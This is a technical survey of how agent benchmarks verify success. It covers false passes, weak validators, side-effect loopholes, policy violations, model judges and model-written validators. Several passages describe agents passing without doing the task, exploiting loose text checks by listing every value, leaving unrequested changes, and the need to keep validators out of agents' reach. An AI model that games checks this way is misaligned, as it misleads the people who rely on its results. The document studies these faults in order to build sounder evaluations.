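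A task can look hard because it is broken or because its validator rejects correct work. Choosing tasks that agents fail could therefore make any faults that survived the audit more common in the subset than in the full benchmark. The missing copy of Wikipedia might have a similar effect. ServiceNow lists no Wikipedia-only tasks in the subset, which suggests that Wikipedia tasks normally involve a second site. If that is true of all 23 tasks that *Web$hell* had to leave out, the subset contains every one of them, and they make up 8.9% of it, compared with 2.8% of the full benchmark.

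## When failed or harmful work is marked as passed

A benchmark can also give an agent credit for a task it did not complete, or for one it completed while causing damage elsewhere. In AgentRewardBench, the scripted checks had a precision of 83.8%, meaning that experts disagreed with about one pass in six. Audits that examine only failed runs, such as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* and Gan and colleagues' review of WebArena-Lite, cannot find these errors.

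False passes are also easier to overlook than false failures, because developers have a reason to investigate when their agent fails a task it seems to have completed, but few people investigate a success.

### Causes and warning signs

| Cause | Example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions are too weak | A validator that checks only for duplicates passes an agent that deletes every expense line | A near miss gets a reward of 1 |
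| The text matching is too loose | A search for "10" finds it inside "100" | Passed answers contain extra values, or are much longer than the reference |
| The task is already satisfied at the start | An earlier agent subscribed to the required forum | The validator returns 1 before the agent's first action |
| The agent guesses | An agent names the right chart label without opening the chart | The agent passes without visiting the page that holds the answer |
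| The damage is outside the inspected records | An agent creates the right incident and deletes an old one | Snapshots from before and after the run differ in ways the task does not explain |
| The agent breaks a rule but reaches the right end state | An agent deletes the right record without asking for the required confirmation | The log lacks a required step or contains a forbidden one |

Guessing is hard to confirm from a final answer, because a lucky guess looks the same as an informed answer. Over many runs, however, guessing affects the pass rate in a predictable way. If a question offers four chart labels, agents that pick one at random will pass about a quarter of the time.

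### Loose text matching

According to *Surfer 2*, 176 WebArena tasks use the `must_include` check, which passes any answer that contains the reference text, and only 45 require an exact match.

If the right answer is "Tuesday", a check that only searches for that word would pass "It was not Tuesday" and a list of all seven days.

*TimeWarp* (2026), another web agent benchmark, matches text only at word boundaries, so "10" does not match "100". Its builders can also list text that must not appear in the answer. The validator converts "thirteen" and "13th" to numbers before comparing, which avoids some of the false failures that stricter matching would cause.

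Matching whole words does not stop an agent from listing every possible answer, and a list of forbidden text catches only the wrong answers its builder anticipated. If the question has one answer, it is safer to require exactly one value in a separate field, much like the structured answers in ServiceNow's WebArena Verified.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, divide benchmark faults into failures of task validity and failures of outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve each task if and only if it has the capability the task targets. Outcome validity means that the check returns a pass if and only if the agent succeeded at the task.

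A task violates task validity if it is broken or if a shortcut lets an agent succeed without the intended skill. A validator that rejects correct work or accepts wrong work violates outcome validity. An oracle supports only half of task validity, because it shows that a solution exists but not that an agent needs the intended skill to pass.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these definitions into 43 items:

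- Ten items concern task validity. The builder should specify tool versions, keep outside services available, clear old data between runs, keep the answers away from the agent and freeze the environment. The builder should also verify the reference answers, confirm that each task is solvable, provide an oracle and investigate odd results.
- Twenty items concern outcome validity, and which ones apply depends on the kind of check. Text checks should accept equivalent wording, handle negation and resist both guesses and exhaustive lists. State checks should accept every valid end state, inspect irrelevant data as well as relevant data, and require more than a trivial change.
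- Thirteen items concern reporting. They include publishing the code, estimating the effect of known flaws, giving confidence intervals, and reporting results for people and for trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and gave one point for each applicable item that a benchmark satisfied. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives the scores as percentages:

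| Benchmark | Subject | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering | 100 | 90 | 92.3 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 100 | 100 | 69.2 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 100 | 60 | 53.8 |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 50 | 100 | 46.2 |
| OSWorld | Desktop tasks | 66.7 | 80 | 46.2 |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance software work | 50 | 80 | 53.8 |
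| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 50 | 100 | 30.8 |
| BIRD | Database queries | 50 | 60 | 46.2 |
| WebArena | Websites | 50 | 40 | 46.2 |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | 0 | 80 | 53.8 |

WebArena has the lowest score for task validity, partly because it has no oracle and nobody had fully verified its reference answers.

The checklist is more useful as a list of questions than as a grade. Every item counts equally, so a missing version number lowers the score as much as a check that passes agents that do nothing. Some scores are also debatable. Zhu and colleagues use τ-bench as an example of poor task validity, yet give it 100% in that category and deduct the points under outcome validity. WebArena gets the point for clearing old data between runs, but Gan and colleagues later saw possible signs of leftover data in at least one WebArena-Lite task.

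#### The agent that did nothing

Some of τ-bench's tasks are deliberately impossible. A customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse. If the validator requires no particular text in the agent's messages, an agent that does nothing passes, because it leaves the database unchanged, which is the correct result.

In Zhu and colleagues' test, an agent that returned immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. They cite a score of 35% for a GPT-4o agent on the same airline tasks. A second trivial agent, which output all the data it could access, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a few tasks require only a short text that appears in that data.

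An agent that checks the ticket, explains the rule and refuses deserves to pass, so τ-bench does not overstate every agent's score by the full 38%. But the validator can't distinguish that agent from one that does nothing, so a score of 35% is weak evidence of any skill. Requiring the agent to name the obstacle, as some WorkArena++ tasks do, would separate the two.

GAIA was the only one of the ten benchmarks to publish a result for a trivial agent.

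#### WebArena's inflated scores

Zhu and colleagues report that problems in WebArena's string matching overstated agents' performance by 5.2%, though their detailed findings give a range of 1.4% to 5.2%. They name two faults: substring matching ignores irrelevant extra content, and the model judge accepts an empty reply when the reference answer is "N/A".

The status codes that ServiceNow requires in WebArena Verified address the empty replies.

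### Errors in both directions

WebArena can both overstate and understate success because its tasks use different checks. A substring match can accept a wrong answer that contains the right word, and an exact match can reject a correct answer written as a full sentence.

The net effect depends on how good the agent is. With recall $r$ and false-pass rate $f$, the reported score equals the true success rate $s$ when false passes and false failures cancel:

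$$f(1-s) = (1-r)s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{f}{f + 1 - r}$$

AgentRewardBench measured a recall of $r = 0.54$ for the validators on WebArena. With that recall and the false-pass rate of roughly 9% estimated earlier, the validators would overstate true success rates below about 16% and understate those above it. An agent that truly succeeds 5% of the time would score about 11%, and one that truly succeeds 60% of the time would score about 36%. These figures are rough, since recall and the false-pass rate can both vary between agents.

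OSWorld can also score agents too low or too high. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points. OSWorld's validators inspect only the state relevant to the task, so they could pass an agent that also did something harmful.

### Changes nobody asked for

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether validators detect unwanted changes. Abrich starts with a run that completes the task correctly, adds one unrequested change, confirms from the stored data that the change took effect, and then has the validator score the run.

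WorkArena's form validator compares the requested fields with the saved record. A script in the page sets a warning flag if other fields change, and the validator gives a reward of 0 if the flag is set. However, submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag.

Abrich filled in one extra field in each of 36 runs on the incident and change-request forms, then called the validator once after submission. The validator passed all 36 runs. Another 48 planned comparisons produced no usable result, so the 36 passes don't show how often the validator would wrongly pass such runs across all forms.

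BrowserGym normally calls the validator after every step, so the validator could detect the flag before submission. Abrich therefore repeated the test on 12 fields, checking after each entry.

| Extra field | When the run filled it | Runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | First | 12 | 0 |
| Drop-down menu | Last | 4 | 0 |
| Text field or link to another record | Last | 8 | 1 |

The cause is probably timing. A browser reports a change to a drop-down menu at once, but a change to a text field only when the user leaves the field. If the agent fills in the text field last, it leaves the field by clicking "Submit", and the new page erases the flag before the validator can read it. Two agents could therefore save identical records but get different rewards because they filled in the form in a different order. When Abrich stored the flag outside the page, the validator rejected all 12 faulty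 runs and passed all 12 correct ones.

AgentRewardBench measured 100% precision for the basic WorkArena tasks. Abrich's result is compatible with that figure, because precision depends on which mistakes the agents make. If the agents in AgentRewardBench rarely filled in extra fields, the fault would hardly have affected the measured precision. The experts might also have missed an extra field in a screenshot.

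WorkArena's validators did much better on the requested work itself. Abrich made 93 runs with something missing or wrong, and the validators rejected 84. The other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value by default. Abrich designed the edits after reading the validators' code, so the contrast may partly reflect where Abrich searched most thoroughly.

Failing to count new records causes similar errors. In one task in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid for dinner. The validator matches each request to a coworker but doesn't count the requests, so it passed a run that requested money from one person twice. Repeating the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks produced six confirmed false passes, from two templates. Adding a check on the number of new records caught all six and still passed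 the correct runs.

Real agents make this kind of mistake. In 29 of 249 published AppWorld runs that created a payment request, the agent repeated an identical call, although all 29 runs failed the task anyway.

WorkArena's check on deletions may have the same weakness. Abrich cites a July 2026 report in WorkArena's issue tracker, based on reading the code, that the validator for deleting a record would also accept the deletion of unrelated records.

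### Broken rules behind a correct result

Even a complete comparison of the database can miss a broken rule. For example, company policy may require the user's consent before a deletion, but the database looks the same whether or not the agent asked for it.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for such violations in τ-bench. GPT-5 read the full record of each run and checked whether the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately and done what it claimed to have done. It also checked whether the agent had respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. Depending on the agent and the domain, 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes had at least one violation.

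Counting only clean successes changed the ranking. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 originally led Kimi-K2-Thinking 68% to 61%, but it trailed 16% to 27% after the correction.

Cao and colleagues then reviewed all 131 flagged successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each agent. The review could not measure how many violations were missed by GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents under test. The violations also differ in seriousness, but an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does.

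The review also found a few runs that passed by accident because the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action.

#### Completion under Policy

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) was designed to score agents partly on whether they follow rules. It runs in BrowserGym and has 375 tasks, with 3,057 rules in total, on GitLab, a shop's administration site and SuiteCRM, a system for managing customer relations. An agent might have to ask before deleting a customer record, leave a field blank instead of inventing a value, or keep a repository private even if the user wants it public. The agent receives the rules with every observation.

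The main measure, Completion under Policy (CuP), counts a completion only if the agent also kept every rule that applied:

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t \cdot \mathbf{1}[V_t = 0]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $C_t$ is 1 if the agent completed task $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $V_t$ is the number of violations on that task. The last factor is 1 if there were no violations and 0 otherwise. An agent that completes three of four tasks but breaks a rule in one of those three has a completion rate of 75% and a CuP of 50%.

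Across three agents, the average completion rate was 24.3% and the average CuP was 15.0%, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved at least one violation.

| Agent | Completion rate | CuP | Share of completions with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 33.8% | 20.0% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

Levy and colleagues say WebVoyager's gap is narrow because it seldom got far enough for the rules to matter, so its 80% does not make it the most careful agent.

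CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more. The completion rate hardly changed, so harder tasks probably do not explain most of the drop. All three agents used GPT-4o, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

The rule checks can also be wrong. To decide whether an agent asked for consent, the validator compares the agent's message with a template and allows some variation in wording. An agent that asked in very different words could be marked as breaking the rule. CuP also depends on the ordinary completion check, so if that check wrongly passes a task, CuP does too unless the agent also broke a rule.

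### Keeping the validator out of the agent's reach

Agents have also passed without doing the task. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found such cases in a review of 3,810 passed runs, mostly on coding benchmarks.

The general safeguard is to keep the validator, its reference answers and the oracle where the agent can neither read nor change them. If the agent can run code, that code should run in a separate container without the benchmark's package or files. The validator should use its own login, with permissions the agent's account lacks. The benchmark's builder should also store verdicts outside the agent's environment. If no task needs the public internet, the builder should block access to it, because the benchmark's code and answers may be online.

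Evidence needs the same protection, so a record that the validator fetches from the server is safer than a flag in the page. The agent can reach a flag in the page, and WorkArena's forms show that such a flag can disappear even when nobody tampers with it. In the checklist review, SWE-Lancer and KernelBench failed the item on keeping answers away from the agent.

Isolating the validator from the agent doesn't fix weak success conditions or prevent side effects. An agent can bill a coworker twice without tampering with the validator, so only better conditions or a review of the run will catch the error.

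### Reading passed runs

Someone should also read a random sample of passed runs. Fifty runs is a reasonable start but can't rule out a modest error rate. If 6% of passes were false, a sample of 50 would contain no false passes about 5% of the time.

The builder can add suspicious runs to the random sample, but should leave them out when estimating the error rate. These include passes with very few actions, passes in which the agent never opened the relevant page, and passes by weak agents on tasks that strong agents fail. Results that look too good are also worth checking. In the security benchmark CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed one type of task and traced this to a fault in the set-up. Success rates fell by 10% after the fix.

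Reviewers need the database changes as well as the screenshots, since an extra record or field may never appear on screen. Mixing passed and failed runs and hiding the verdicts would keep the original score from influencing reviewers. They also need written criteria. Two members of Luo and colleagues' team independently judged whether 39 passed runs deserved to pass. They agreed on 34, and the same person was stricter in all five disagreements.

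After repairing a fault, the builder should rerun the oracle and the control runs, then have agents attempt the task again and read the new runs that pass. Luo and colleagues found that a repair could block the recorded way of getting an undeserved pass but leave another open. They also treat a repaired task as unvalidated until at least one agent has passed it legitimately.

Saved runs give a quick first test of a repair. Abrich applied the new AppWorld count checks to 13 old runs that had passed, and all 13 passed again. In one of them, the agent had also started playing music without being asked, and neither version of the validator flagged it.

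## Choosing between scripted checks, model judges and human review

A benchmark builder can have a script, a language model or a person decide whether a run succeeded. The case for scripts, and so for certifiable rewards, is that a script gives the same verdict every time, costs almost nothing per run, does not rely on the agent's account of its own work, and can supply the training reward. Each of these advantages is real but limited.

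### Repeatable verdicts

A script that applies fixed rules to the same end state should always return the same verdict, but a model judge may not. In AgentProofBench, Ning and colleagues ran a model judge at temperature zero, which minimises randomness. Given identical data from one failed run, the judge passed the run in one assessment and failed it in another.

Scripted checks can also be inconsistent. *VerifierBench* excluded a command-line task because its official validator gave opposite verdicts on the same test case. Zhang and colleagues dropped two programming tasks for the same reason in their work on Veritas, a system that generates validators.

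A check can return the same wrong verdict on every run, as with WebArena's incorrect count of 24 orders, but a consistent error is easier to find and correct than one that varies between runs.

### Cost per run

Scripts are much faster than model judges. In AgentProofBench, the median check took 0.58 seconds with a model-written program and 20.69 seconds with a judge. Writing a program cost a median of 1.7 or 7.7 cents in fees, depending on the model, and the program became cheaper than the judge after about a dozen uses.

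Hand-written scripts take far longer to recover their cost. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes training a web agent with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A typical training run needed 43,200 judge calls and cost about $545, or 1.3 cents per call. Suppose an engineer paid $60 an hour needs eight hours to write and test one oracle and validator. That labor costs $480, which would buy about 38,000 judge calls. Savings on judge fees alone therefore rarely justify writing the pair by hand, and the builder needs another reason, such as accuracy or speed.

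Human review is the slowest option. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* cites a 2024 study in which a model judge that could inspect the work cut evaluation time from 86 hours to 2 and agreed with experts about 90% of the time.

### Independence from the agent's account

A validator that reads the database is unaffected by an agent's false claim of success. This advantage depends on the evidence the validator reads, so a script that reads the conversation can lose it. Zhang and colleagues found that a model-written validator for one customer-service task accepted a run because the conversation contained a date of birth, although the database recorded no identity check. In Veritas, the model that writes the validator is told to give the stored state priority over the conversation whenever both bear on a requirement.

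A model judge can also give screenshots precedence over the agent's claims, and *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does. When the task is to answer a question, even a script has to rely on the agent's answer.

### From oracle runs to training examples

Every successful oracle run is a worked solution that a model can learn from. WorkArena++ provides a way to record thousands of these runs and allows training on any seed outside the ten it reserves for evaluation.

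Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *WorkForceAgent-R1*, turned WorkArena's oracles into training data as follows:

1. They set aside ten configurations for each of the 33 tasks, and used a language model to alter them so that they differed from the benchmark's own.
2. They ran `cheat()` on each configuration and recorded every page and action.
3. They discarded runs that failed or contained invalid actions.
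4. They split the remaining runs into single steps. The input is the current page with the earlier actions, and the target is the oracle's next action.
5. They trained a model to predict that action, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

The third step was necessary because the oracles were occasionally inconsistent, so a builder should not assume that every recorded solution is good.

Zhuang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and learns from a reward. The reward was 1 if an action matched the oracle's exactly and 0.1 if only its type was right, with another 0.1 for correct formatting. On WorkArena, the resulting agents outperformed those trained with fine-tuning alone by 10.26% to 16.59%.

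This reward did not use the validator, because Zhuang and colleagues considered live feedback impractical. An agent that took a different valid route would have earned little reward, even though `validate()` would have passed it. Oracle runs also follow a direct route, so they contain few examples of searching or recovering from a mistake.

WebArena has similar training data. According to *WebAgent-R1* (2025), scripted solvers produced 1,186 valid training samples on its websites.

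### Rewards as a filter and as a signal

Researchers can also use rewards to select good runs from an agent. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model attempt tasks, kept only its successful runs, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on them. They then trained the smaller model further by reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward. The combination beat either method alone on WorkArena and on MiniWoB++, a set of simpler web tasks. On MiniWoB++, it matched the best result of fine-tuning alone while using 55% of the computation.

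When runs are filtered for training data, a false pass adds a failed run whose mistakes the model learns to copy, while a false failure discards a good example. Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs are correct. With the precision and recall that Lù and colleagues measured in AgentRewardBench, scripted checks would keep about 168 correct runs and 32 wrong ones. Their most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, would keep about 249 correct runs and 108 wrong ones, giving a larger training set in which 30% of the runs are wrong.

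In reinforcement learning, false failures can do more than waste data. Vattikonda and colleagues used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

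If four of eight attempts are correct, a perfect validator gives each correct attempt an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If the validator instead passes only two of the correct attempts and one wrong one, each pass gets 1.29 and each fail gets −0.77, so training pushes the model away from two correct solutions and towards a wrong one. The correct attempts still have a higher mean advantage than the wrong ones, but it falls from 1 to 0.26.

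Random errors mainly slow learning. Systematic errors are worse because the agent can learn to exploit them. For example, if a loose text check passes any answer that contains the right value, training can teach the agent to list every value it finds.

If all eight attempts at a task get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reduces this problem with generated validators that award partial credit. In a newsletter task, 35% of the reward is for submitting a valid email address with the right option selected, 30% for a matching stored record, and 35% for the site's confirmation.

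### What scripts leave out

Scripted checks need updating when an application changes, and for some tasks nobody can write one. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to draw a picture, where no list of conditions could cover every acceptable result.

These limits push builders towards tasks that are easy to check. ServiceNow, for example, openly replaced a question about a product's main criticisms with a request for its low-rated reviews. If many builders do the same, benchmarks will have many tasks that involve forms and filters but few that require writing or judgment, and a high score will be weaker evidence of ability at ordinary office work. The same bias can affect training. *Weblica* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge so that its training can include open-ended tasks, and reports 88% agreement with human evaluations.

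Stored answers go out of date on live websites. A judge can read the current page instead, but it can't make the task repeatable. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, leaves out shopping and travel tasks because their prices and pages change too quickly.

Scores on live sites also depend heavily on the evaluation procedure. *Emergence WebVoyager* standardises how evaluators set up tasks, handle failures and label runs on WebVoyager, a live-site benchmark. With this procedure, annotators agreed on 95.9% of outcomes, and OpenAI's Operator agent succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported. Part of that gap may come from changes in the tasks rather than errors in the original evaluation.

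### What model judges achieve

None of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested in 2025 exceeded 70% precision overall. The best reached 69.8%, but the results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Precision of scripted checks | Precision of the GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| WorkArena++ | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| VisualWebArena | 85.2% | 63.0% |
| WebArena | 79.0% | 70.2% |
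| AssistantBench | 25.0% | 77.8% |

The scripts were more precise on the four benchmarks with controlled websites. On AssistantBench, where agents search the live web, the judge was far more precise, although that sample was small.

Judges have since passed 70%. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a November test on 292 of the runs in AgentRewardBench, taken from WebArena, WorkArena and VisualWebArena. The judges received the steps and the text of the final page but no screenshots. The table compares these results with others on similar tasks.

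| Checker | Test runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted checks | AgentRewardBench | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o judge, 2025 | AgentRewardBench | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| SeekJudge-9B, 2026 | AgentRewardBench | 74.2% | 79.2% |
| Generative judges, 2026 | 292 AgentRewardBench runs | 77–89% | 35–65% |
| Kev-4B, a small decision model, 2026 | 292 AgentRewardBench runs | 65.3% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in the Codex agent, 2026 | CUAStepBench | 87.2% | 70.3% |
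| Human expert | CUAStepBench | 80.3% | 84.1% |

Much like the scripts, the generative judges of late 2026 produce few false passes and many false failures. SeekJudge-9B is more balanced. Some judges return a probability, so the builder can raise the threshold for a pass, which increases precision but lowers recall. CUAStepBench, Wan and colleagues' own test, covers runs on web, desktop and mobile applications. They deliberately kept runs that were hard to judge, and even the human expert was wrong about one pass in five.

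#### A low false-pass rate can hide low precision

Rosset and colleagues designed their Universal Verifier, a model judge, to avoid false passes. It writes its criteria from the task alone, so it can't adapt them to what the agent did. It then ranks the screenshots from the run by relevance to each criterion, checks the most relevant ones, and checks separately for unwanted side effects.

The judge passed 1% of failed runs in one set of 140 and 8% in another of 106. It rejected about a third of the successful runs in each set. It agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other.

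Only about one run in six succeeded in the smaller set, so even with a false-pass rate of 8%, the published rates imply that the judge's precision was only 60% to 65%. Its precision was about 99% in the larger set, where more than half the runs succeeded. A builder who plans to train on the passes should therefore measure precision on runs from the agent that will generate the training data.

Changing the judge can also change a published score substantially. A GPT-5 agent scored 90.6% under WebVoyager's own judge but 71.0% under the Universal Verifier. The true success rate could lie between the two, since the Universal Verifier tends to reject correct work.

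#### Disagreement about the human labels

A judge's precision and recall depend on how the human annotators define success. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 AgentRewardBench runs that experts had labelled successful, and considered eight of them failures under their own guidelines. If they are right, a strict judge can lose recall on AgentRewardBench by correctly marking a run as a failure.

People also miss failures. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the judge's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes, nearly always from success to failure. Some of these changes probably corrected oversights, but a confident explanation can persuade a reviewer to accept the judge's mistake. This is another reason to hide the judge's verdicts from reviewers.

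#### Training with a judge's reward

Wan and colleagues trained two models in three application areas, using rewards from either SeekJudge or the scripts in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Averaged over the six combinations of model and area, the test success rate was 3.3 percentage points higher with SeekJudge's rewards than with the scripted ones (standard error 1.15), even though OSWorld's scripts scored the test.

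With the scripted reward, the models did better on the training tasks and worse on new ones, so they may have adapted to its checks. SeekJudge's default reward also contains more information because it scores individual steps. In one setting, a pass-or-fail version still beat the script by 5.5 points. Each area had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, so the result shows that a judge can match a script in training, but not that it usually will.

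### Validators written by models

If a model could write reliable validators, a benchmark builder would get the speed of scripted checks without most of the labour. *VerifierBench* tests whether models can do this on 222 tasks in tool use, customer service, everyday apps and programming. The model writes a validator from the task's instruction and environment, and the validator then judges hidden correct and incorrect solutions.

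Across 19 models, the validators rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the right ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best balance, rejecting 94.6% of wrong solutions and accepting 67.4% of right ones. Tasks that depend on the final state of an environment, which are the closest to WorkArena's, were the hardest. On these, the validators accepted an average of 27.7% of right solutions.

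Most of these false failures came from validators that rejected every solution to their task. One such validator, for a banking task, had a list of permitted operations that omitted a harmless database query. The model that wrote it had tested it only on a solution without that query, and even that test never passed. A builder should use a model-written validator only after it has accepted the oracle's run and at least one different correct run.

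To prevent such errors, Veritas gives the model a list of the evidence the validator will receive, a library of rules from the relevant field, and nine principles for writing checks. Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven ordinary coding agents that used the same model, GLM-5.2. They measured agreement with the official verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and counted a missing verdict as an error.

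| Benchmark | Best ordinary agent | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The gains are modest, and Zhang and colleagues ran most configurations only once. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's coding agent outperformed Veritas on all three benchmarks where they could compare the two. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's validators accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

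The writing principles mattered most. Without them, agreement on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25 because the model added checks that rejected correct work. When official validators erred, they tended to accept incorrect work. Of the 146 for τ²-bench, 33 accepted at least one near miss, and another 23 gave full marks to a run that did nothing.

*OpenComputer* (2026) adds a useful safeguard. It tests each generated validator against the running application, and any part that fails goes back for repair.

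### AgentProofBench in full

AgentProofBench examines whether a model-written validator still works when the starting data change, and what happens when an agent depends on its verdicts. Its 97 tasks use copies of four business web services: Linear, Slack, Box and a calendar. The validators use the services' APIs to read data from before and after the run, so the benchmark does not test validators that inspect open browser pages. Two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, wrote the validators with reasoning turned off.

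In one task, the agent had to assign garden Plot B3 to Rashida and keep the plot's initial status. Pro wrote two validators for this task. The one described earlier still required "Active" when the new starting status was "Dormant", but the other compared the status before and after the run and judged every outcome correctly. Generating several validators and investigating their disagreements could therefore expose such a mistake.

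#### Letting the validator control the agent

Ning and colleagues then used validators to decide when to deliver an agent's work. If the validator passed the work, the system delivered it. Otherwise, the system sent the agent a message that the check had not accepted the result, and the agent could continue, at most twice.

They paired 44 agent runs with validators written for the old starting data. For each run, they started the test once from the agent's finished work and once from a copy saved after its first round of changes. Separately, they tested each validator on right and wrong outcomes for the new data.

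Thirty-three of the assigned validators made no errors on these test outcomes, and 32 of them led to correct delivery from both starting points. Only one of the 11 validators that made errors led to correct delivery from both. Those 11 withheld 17 results, 13 of which were correct.

Rejecting correct work can also lead an agent to make a real error. One validator relied on outdated data, so it rejected an agent's correct assignment to the current team. The agent then moved two issues to the team that had been correct under the old data, and the validator passed the incorrect result.

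The agents did at least as well without a checker as with one. In the comparison below, they started from the partly finished work and either received a neutral request to continue or had to satisfy a validator or a judge.

| Method | Correct deliveries, Flash agent | Correct deliveries, Pro agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to continue | 20 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Model-written validator | 17 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
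| Model judge | 20 of 22 | 21 of 22 |

The 32 of 33 result strongly supports testing validators on the data they will check, but the group with errors is small, both starting points come from the same run, and the study covers only two models. The test also requires known right and wrong outcomes for every new starting state. Intact and spoiled oracle runs on the new data can supply both.

#### Programs and judges with the same evidence

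AgentProofBench also compares the two kinds of checker fairly, by giving them access to the same data. These results are for Flash:

| Measure | Model-written program | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty results passed, in tasks on collections of items | 3.5% | 31.7% |
| Correct results passed, in the same tasks | 77.8% | 98.6% |
| Balanced accuracy on ordinary agent runs | 92.1% | 99.0% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct runs passed and the share of failed runs rejected. The judge was better on ordinary runs, but it passed nearly a third of the faulty results on tasks involving a collection, such as a set of files. A program can check every item in a loop, so it suits tasks like deleting duplicate expenses.

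### A decision procedure

Before choosing a checker, the builder should write down what counts as success and have two people use that definition to judge the same few runs. If they disagree, the task needs a clearer instruction. The table then gives a starting point for choosing the checker.

| Task | Main checker | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Change records, or filter a list, in a controlled application | Script | Human review of a sample |
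| Find a fact in fixed data | Script that compares values by type | Review of rejected answers |
| Write a report or design a page | Judge with written criteria | Human labels to measure the judge's errors |
| Work on a live website | Judge, with saved screenshots and the date | Human review soon after the run |
| Follow rules in a conversation | Script for recorded actions, judge for the wording | Human review of apparent violations |
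| A small evaluation with serious consequences | Two people, working separately | Script for details that screenshots can hide |

Many tasks need more than one checker. If an agent has to order a laptop and write a polite message to its new owner, a script can check the order and a model judge can assess the message. *ParaAgent* (2026) combines checkers across tasks, using the programmatic score where a task has one and a judge elsewhere.

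The builder should measure a judge's errors on runs from current agents, then keep its model, prompt and threshold unchanged for the whole evaluation. If human reviewers confirm 85 of 100 runs that the judge passed, the 95% confidence interval for its precision is about 78% to 92%. A high threshold is usually best for selecting training data, because agents trained on false passes learn errors. For a published score, the builder should also measure recall, because a judge that rejects correct work will understate the success rates of good agents.

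Human review can cover every verdict, as in *WeaveBench* (2026), where a co-author spot-checked each of the judge's verdicts. It takes less work to run both a script and a judge, then have people review every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. Wan and colleagues' comparison suggests that there can be few disagreements to review. A judge and OSWorld-style scripted checks differed on 71 of about 1,000 runs, and blind reviewers sided with the judge more often than with the scripts.

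Suppose an evaluation has 330 runs, and the script passes 190 of them:

| Verdicts | Runs | Reviewed | Correct among those reviewed | Estimated correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 180 | 30 | 29 | 174 |
| Both fail | 110 | 30 | 1 | 3.7 |
| They disagree | 40 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Total | 330 | 100 | – | 199.7 |

The script's score is $190/330 = 57.6\%$, and the estimate after review is $199.7/330 = 60.5\%$. Assuming the reviewers are right, the estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points because people reviewed only some of the agreements. The builder should publish both numbers. If the errors cluster in a few templates, the next step is to repair and retest those validators, then rescore any runs with enough saved evidence.
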